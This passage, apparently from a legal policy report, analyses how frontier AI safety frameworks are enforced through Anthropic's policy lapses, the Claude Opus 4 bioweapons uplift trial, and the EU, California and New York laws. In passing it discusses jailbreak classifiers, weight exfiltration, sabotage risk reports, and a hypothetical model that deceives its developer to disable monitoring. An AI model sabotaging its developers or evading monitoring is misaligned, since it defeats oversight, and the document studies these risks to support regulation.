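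Approval regulation avoids waiting for a lawsuit. A company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a version for frontier AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. Before a training run above some compute threshold, the developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that it has agreed safety and security measures in place. The regulator then authorises training.
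2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states how the developer may deploy it and which protections must continue afterwards.

The case for such a system draws on a 1937 drug disaster. The S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* compares the AI industry with the drug industry before the disaster, because AI developers' own safety tests were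 still voluntary.

Regulatory approval addresses several weaknesses of negligence law. A regulator doesn't have to trace an attack back to a particular model, and a company can't ignore the risk of a catastrophe just because it couldn't pay for the damage. There are few frontier developers, and their products already go through fairly standard stages at which a regulator could step in.

But the regulator would need a list of requirements that together show a model is safe, as well as reliable experiments for testing each one. *Certified Safe* names both among the main obstacles. The companies left the same gaps when they wrote "sufficiently" and "acceptable" into their frameworks. Requiring a regulator's approval does not fill these gaps, but it gives the decision to someone who isn't selling the model. A company might also use an unapproved model internally, where the regulator may not notice.

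Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with less expertise than the FAA would probably have to rely on developers even more.

### The British workplace model

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and gives them a similar duty to protect the public from the risks of their business. Breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. Inspectors can order improvements or stop an activity that risks serious injury. The standard that the British government suggested to AI companies in 2023, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from the same tradition.

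"Reasonably practicable" requires more than Hand's formula does. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the cost, time and trouble of avoiding it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

In the invented example, the safeguard costs $5 million a year. If it prevents $20 million in expected damage, both tests require it. If it prevents only $1 million, Hand's formula does not require the safeguard, but under the British test the company would have to argue that a cost of five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. The courts have not fixed a ratio, and a judge might well reject that argument when thousands of lives are at stake.

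The burden of proof also differs. An American plaintiff has to show that a precaution was reasonable, while in a British prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This difference would matter a great deal for AI, because nobody can say with confidence whether a safeguard cuts the risk by 0.2 points or 0.01. That uncertainty tends to help the developer in an American court, but it would count against the developer under the British rule.

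The Act requires every employer with at least five workers to have a written health and safety policy, but complying with that policy does not prove that the employer has met its duty. Codes of practice that the regulator has approved carry more weight. If prosecutors prove that an employer ignored a relevant part of such a code, the court will find a breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. An AI law on this model would require each developer to have a framework, but only a code that a public body had approved would affect the burden of proof. Prosecutors would enforce the general duty. Victims could not sue for breach of it, just as they cannot under the 1974 Act, so they would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

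## October 2024 to February 2026: how the commitments worked in practice

### Four lapses under Anthropic's first policy

When Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic listed four lapses:

| What version 1.0 required | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished its latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
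| Sample tasks for measuring autonomy | Switched to other tasks without updating the policy, as version 1.0 arguably required | Stopped fixing tests in advance |
| Enough effort to draw out a model's abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Ran tests in one area that could not establish the buffer | Dropped the buffer |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three days, which its teams spent improving the tests, but the missing techniques are more worrying. One was best-of-N sampling, in which the tester runs a model several times on the same task and keeps the best answer. Leaving it out can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while one who keeps the best of ten attempts has a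 65% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.9^10).

A court could easily establish that tests were three days late, but it would need experts to explain what a competent tester would have tried. If a legislature punished only the breaches that are easiest to prove, it would encourage developers to rush tests to meet deadlines. Anthropic found that its own three-month deadline had that effect. Requiring developers to record the techniques they used, and to show the record to an inspector, would address the quality of testing more directly.

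Outsiders learned of these lapses because Anthropic chose to publish them. It also decided how serious they were, and in three of the four cases it relaxed the rule it had broken. Its reasons were fairly good, but a law that requires a company to follow its own framework without limiting amendments would let any company respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

### The bioweapons trial for Claude Opus 4

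On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The system card, a report on the model's tests published with the release, distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is relatively easy, so a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that a model that passes has probably crossed it. Anthropic ran mostly rule-out tests because rule-in tests usually require trials with human volunteers.

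It did run one such trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
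| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors. In its analysis, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and treated 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists had also questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, although the model did poorly on other important parts.

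If a statute had copied the 2.8 limit, it would not have required the stronger safeguards for Opus 4. The ratio is also very uncertain because the groups were so small. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit.

A legislature could account for this by requiring the whole range of plausible ratios to be below the limit. Anthropic does not specify what its ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and from about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 would pass and Opus 4 would not, which matches what Anthropic decided. The rule would also reward larger trials, since with the same averages Opus 4 could have passed if each group had included nearly 120 people. (If the figures are standard errors, the intervals are much wider and neither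 model would pass.)

A separate problem is that the upper limit may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that five times the internet group's score is 125%. No model could have reached that limit unless scores can exceed 100%. Outsiders could not check whether they can, because Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric or the range of possible scores. A court would need both the rubric and the range to apply a number like this.

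Few other companies had results that a court could compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only Anthropic among seven developers. Ho and Berg also mention an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3.

### The safeguards that went live

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new defences. The most important are classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information as the model works. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

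Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with a long series of steps, so one leaked fact does much less damage than a method that works every time. Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for such methods. They found a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found effective fixes. It also set up slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and let vetted users apply for exemptions.

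To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access needs a physical key, a written justification and a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic's limits were still preliminary, and it did not claim that they already gave its security team that extra time.

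Security staff made up 5.2% of the company, just within the 5 to 10% range predicted in the policy. A court could verify that figure from payroll records, but it would learn little from it about whether the company could prevent theft.

### Changing the rule eight days earlier

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had stopped requiring protection against insiders with access to the weights. It explained that the biological threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. It said the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For the AI research threshold, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally would not involve stolen weights.

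This is a reasonable argument about where the larger risk lies, but theft is more dangerous than it implies. A thief who put the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards. Outside hackers also often take over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders can weaken protection against the criminal groups that the standard still covers.

The timing is harder to defend. Under the policy, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, or equally strong interim measures, once it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. If that happened before 14 May, the stricter wording applied. Outsiders could not tell when it happened or whether Anthropic met the stricter wording.

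The meaning of "insider" caused another dispute in November 2025. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a model's weights are only as safe as the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies, and the post argued that it probably could not resist spies who worked for its cloud providers. After an exchange with Anthropic staff, its author concluded that the company probably counted the providers' employees as insiders and their executives as "sophisticated" insiders, whom the standard excludes from the threats it covers. The author called this an extreme stretch of the word. Anthropic's executives settle ambiguities in the policy, but if the standard were in a statute, a judge would decide what "insider" meant.

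In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) criticised Anthropic for dropping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The promise had included tests that would warn of ASL-4, but the policy still had no detailed ones when Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 version was "outdated" and that changes went through a defined process, with board approval.

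Anthropic was right that its current policy no longer contained the promise. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 version got less than that version promised, even if Anthropic never broke a rule in force. A legislature could prevent this by holding a developer to the version that applied when it began training a model, and allowing later changes only if they strengthen the safeguards.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

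Anthropic called the ASL-3 activation "precautionary" because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. That description is a little misleading, because Anthropic's own rule required the safeguards in that situation. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the public announcement, acknowledges that the company must upgrade if it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic could remove the safeguards only if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

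OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, the first time it had launched a model with that rating. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

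Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no rule that unresolved doubt counts as crossing a threshold, so it could have kept testing both times, but it chose to be cautious.

The difficulty comes from the tests. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model can significantly help a novice. They give it a rule-out test that 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass.

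- If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40), or about 2%.
- If it passes, the chance rises to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or about 32%.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, evaluators can be nearly sure that it lacks that capability, but when it passes, they are still quite unsure whether it is dangerous. As models improve and pass more of these tests, companies lose their best evidence that the models are safe, without gaining proof that they are dangerous.

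Ho and Berg found that this had already happened with many of the published biology tests. Models scored close to the maximum on most of them and often beat human experts. On one of the hardest, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But written questions do not measure whether someone can handle cells in a laboratory or obtain the equipment unnoticed. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests did not rule out the danger.

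A trial in a real laboratory would be more convincing, and Anthropic had funded longer studies of practical skills. Even these might not settle the question, because volunteers in a well-equipped laboratory avoid some of the obstacles a terrorist would face but also have less time and motivation.

For a legislator, who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than how the law describes the dangerous capability. A law could require safeguards "if a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon". A regulator suing under it would normally have to prove that the model more likely than not had this capability, so a 32% chance would not be enough. If the law instead required safeguards unless the developer could show that its model lacked the capability, the same evidence would trigger the duty.

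The second wording also gives companies a reason to test, because they have to apply the safeguards until they have evidence that they don't need them. Under the first wording, a company that avoids testing produces no evidence that it needs the safeguards. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any tests for biological risk.

This would put expensive safeguards on some harmless models, and the filters would block some legitimate biologists. The legislature would also have to decide how convincing the developer's evidence must be. Requiring certainty would subject almost every capable model to the safeguards, while requiring only "reasonable grounds" might let a company rely on its own optimistic reading of the results.

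### Sabotage reports instead of a firm answer

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its AI research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had noted the problem in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

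If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Such a report assesses whether a model might use its access to tamper with its developers' work or systems, and what would stop it. Anthropic published an external version of its Opus 4.6 report, concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible.

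This was a sensible response to the uncertainty. The reports cover much of what the written case would have covered, and Anthropic did not wait for an answer it might never get. The decision was also more lenient than the one on biological weapons nine months earlier. Anthropic had treated doubt about Opus 4 as enough to count the threshold as crossed, but it ruled out the research threshold for Opus 4.6 despite serious doubts about its methods. This made little practical difference because Anthropic already used ASL-3 security for its strongest models. The next research threshold requires at least ASL-4 security, which is much more expensive, so a company in similar doubt would have a much stronger reason to declare that its model was below it.

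The threshold itself would make a poor legal trigger. Only Anthropic knows what work its junior researchers do, and that work changes as they hand more of it to Claude. Outsiders could more easily compare a new model with Opus 4.5, since they can run both on the same tasks, though lawyers could still dispute what "clearly" means. A legislature could avoid that dispute by requiring a report for every new frontier model. Developers would then write some reports about models that pose little danger, which seems a modest burden for the few companies that build frontier models. But a report does not protect anyone by itself, so the law would still need a way to decide when a developer must add safeguards.

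### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI's founder argued in 2023 that these policies were risk management done wrong, and the organization later graded twelve of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

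Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that addresses it partially, with few details, gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

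| Group | Median | Highest company score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Nearly all of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

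The scores depend heavily on the benchmark, which comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people. They describe it as aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that the company does a third of what safety requires. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can dispute individual grades.

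The last column of the table is more useful to a court than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company got on each criterion and combined them. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In *The T.J. Hooper*, other tugs' working radios helped show that the precaution was practicable. Similarly, a developer will find it harder to call a measure unrealistic if a competitor has committed to it. The plaintiff would still have to show that the competitor does what it promised.

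The scores cannot establish that, because Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents. They mention that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. Grok 4 also exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A careful company that publishes little could score worse than it deserves. The grades also do not measure whether a provision is any good, so a company can get credit for a threshold that is far too high.

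They do indicate how much a company has promised in terms specific enough that a breach could be identified. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. A court cannot enforce a promise to act "as appropriate", so a legislator would need to set minimum contents for every framework and give someone access to the test records.

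## 2025: Europe, California and New York write frameworks into law

In 2025 the European Union, California and New York each decided what a large AI developer's safety framework has to cover. All three let the companies set their own capability thresholds. The EU arranged for officials to see much of the evidence behind a company's decisions, while the two American states relied mainly on published documents and incident reports.

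### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware that holds them. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced models and could do widespread harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU presumes a model is highly capable if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, took six times that, so the Act would presumably cover it.

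These duties are very general, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code that explains how to meet them. The experts took nine months, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out on 10 July.

A developer that signs the Code must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework three months earlier.

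For each of the four risks, the developer defines "systemic risk tiers", which are similar to capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The developer also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

Northlake, the invented company behind Heron 2, had a threshold for models that "significantly help" novices to make a pathogen. That wording would probably not count as "measurable". Northlake would need something like "novices score at least twice as high with the model as with the internet alone". Heron 2 would cross that tier, because novices scored 51% with it and 24% with the internet alone. But Northlake chooses the number, and the same result would fall below the tier if the company had chosen three times instead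 of twice.

The developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, but the Code doesn't specify its size. The Code also doesn't require numerical estimates of risk, and a rating such as "moderate" is enough. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

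The Code is more specific about security. At a minimum, developers must protect their model weights against insiders and against a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, spies who have infiltrated the company, and the AI model itself. A signatory could not easily exclude employees with access to the weights from the threats it must guard against, as Anthropic did in its policy in May 2025. The security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

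The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. The report includes the relevant test results, a description of how testers scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The scoring description would have helped with Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons trial, which outsiders could not check because the company did not publish its grading rubric. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

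The AI Office does not approve the model before release. The developer may submit its Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The developer must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must also review its framework every year and record any failure to follow it. Anthropic did this voluntarily in 2024, when it reviewed its lapses under its first policy.

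### Who signed, and what signing means

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. As Zhang and colleagues explain, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so another way. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) therefore calls the Code the "default" route to compliance.

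The Code states on its first page that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so it is not a safe harbour. A signatory that ignores its framework mainly loses the easiest way to show that it complies. If it has also broken the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Victims would have to sue under national law, because the Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive.

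### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. A bill analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Heron 2, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is below the training threshold, but later training also counts. If Northlake used another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve Heron 2, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply to Northlake.

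A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders
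- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight

The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any.

SB 53 also lets developers amend their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped protecting against certain insiders. SB 53 would allow this kind of change, and would have let Anthropic announce it after the release. The law does not specify whether a developer has to follow the old version until it publishes the new one, and a court may have to decide.

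#### What counts as a catastrophe

The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

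The last condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal uses a model to write a worm and directs the attack himself, the damage does not count, even if it exceeds $1 billion. Most frontier frameworks and the EU's Code cover this kind of misuse, but a developer that followed SB 53 closely could leave it out of its framework.

The definition also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. Anthropic used a similar baseline in 2023.

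#### Reports and penalties

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish this information in a system card. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

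SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not require a developer to announce that it has broken its framework, but it protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

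Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would have been more than $10 million for any model trained from scratch that the bill covered. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

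### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter at first. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reported that the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. That version also barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

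Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she did so on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new version replaced the whole article with one that closely follows SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

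MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the bar as applying to models that the developer itself "determines" would create an unreasonable risk. If a court had read it that way, the bar would have done little to restrain an overconfident developer. Even so, a company whose staff had found an unreasonable risk could not legally have released the model. Neither state's final law contains such a rule.

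The final New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue limits as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for a framework. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are not covered, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. There are several differences from California:

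- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject.
- The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law, including extra reporting requirements.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs.

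The disclosure statement contains only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It is a little like a licence, but the office has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

New York's deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" is 72 hours, against 15 days in California. In both states the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the two states define such an incident more narrowly than the EU does, as these invented cases show:

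| What happens | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| An attacker uses a model to cripple a hospital's computers, and nobody is hurt | 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise probably 5 | No report | No report |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
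| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, which makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but no harm follows | No fixed deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

Worryingly, the duty to report a theft begins in both California and New York only after the theft has led to death or injury.

### Who makes the decisions

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
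|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer, but it must set measurable tiers for four named risks | The developer | The developer |
| Who judges whether safeguards suffice? | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signs | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes, if it is a large developer |
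| Can release be forbidden? | Signatories must not release a model whose risk they find unacceptable; the Commission can restrict or recall models under Article 93 of the Act | No | Only for failing to file a disclosure statement or pay the fee |

California and New York made it illegal for a developer to break its safety promises, but they let the developer decide how much to promise. A company that promises four rounds of red-teaming and does three breaks the law, while a company that promises one round and does one does not, even though it tested its model less thoroughly.

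The EU's Code partly avoids this result because the developer must also justify its tiers and safeguards to officials who can disagree. A developer that promised a single round would have to explain why one was enough. How well this works depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to reject a bad explanation.

### What the state laws mean for a negligence claim

The California and New York statutes both provide that their duties are additional to those under other laws. Neither creates a duty of reasonable care, but the existing duty in negligence law still applies, so a developer that complies with the statutes can still lose a negligence case.

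Victims cannot sue directly over a violation of the framework requirements. New York's law expressly rules this out, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) interprets SB 53 the same way. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the violation as evidence. California's presumption of negligence against anyone who breaks a safety statute would probably help someone injured in a bioweapons attack, but not a hospital that loses $20 million to a human-directed worm, because that is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

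The legislators' stated reasons may also help plaintiffs. Both legislatures found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These findings do not bind a jury, but a plaintiff could quote them against a developer that had no framework or a very thin one. The EU's Code could be useful evidence too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape what is expected of developers around the world. If most leading companies have agreed in Europe to protect their model weights against insiders, they will find it hard to argue in an American court that doing so is impractical.

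New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else, such as the attacker, was responsible for the harm.

### Does it work to make companies plan?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are examples of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to make a plan but lets it choose the measures. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) concludes that the case for this approach over prescribing a technology or a result is strongest when regulators cannot easily measure the result, and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for a single prescribed method.

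Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Nobody can measure how much a framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The companies are similar, but their methods change within months, so a detailed technical rule could be out of date before it took effect.

Whether such a law changes anything depends on the firm's incentives. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning has a cost, C. Carrying out the plan then brings the firm a payoff, M, which is negative if the plan costs more than it earns. The firm does not know M until it has made the plan, so it has to decide whether to plan from the expected value, E(M). This gives four cases:

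| | Carrying out the plan pays (M > 0) | Carrying out the plan costs money (M < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > C) | No law needed | Require firms to carry out their plans |
| Planning does not look worthwhile (E(M) < C) | Require firms to plan | Require both |

They thought the bottom right case was probably the most common. That seems right for much of AI safety, because tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive and the most likely result is commercially bad news. California and New York were therefore right to require developers to write frameworks and comply with them.

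A firm that cares only about money will follow its safety framework only if the net cost is less than the expected penalty for ignoring it. Suppose SB 53 covers Northlake's next model, and Northlake's framework requires better security before release, which would delay the release by two months and cost $30 million in lost sales. If the attorney general has a 50% chance of finding out and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, and Northlake saves $29.5 million by ignoring the framework. The fine would have to be more than $60 million to make compliance worthwhile. The state might count several violations, and Northlake could also lose customers and staff or lose a negligence case, but the statutory fine itself adds very little incentive to comply.

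Enforcing plans can also discourage firms from making them. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm thinks planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, so the expected value of planning is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls by $200,000 to −$100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer cannot avoid writing a framework, but under SB 53 it can write one that promises few tests.

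Coglianese and Lazer warn that if a regulator can't tell a good plan from a bad one, firms will probably write plans that minimise their own costs. Judging plans has proved difficult in food safety. American meat plants, like seafood processors, must have plans to prevent contamination, and federal inspectors can read the plants' records and take samples. Yet government auditors found in 2002 that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. California's Office of Emergency Services has an even harder job, because SB 53 gives it no power to demand a developer's test records or examine a model.

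#### Evidence from toxic chemicals

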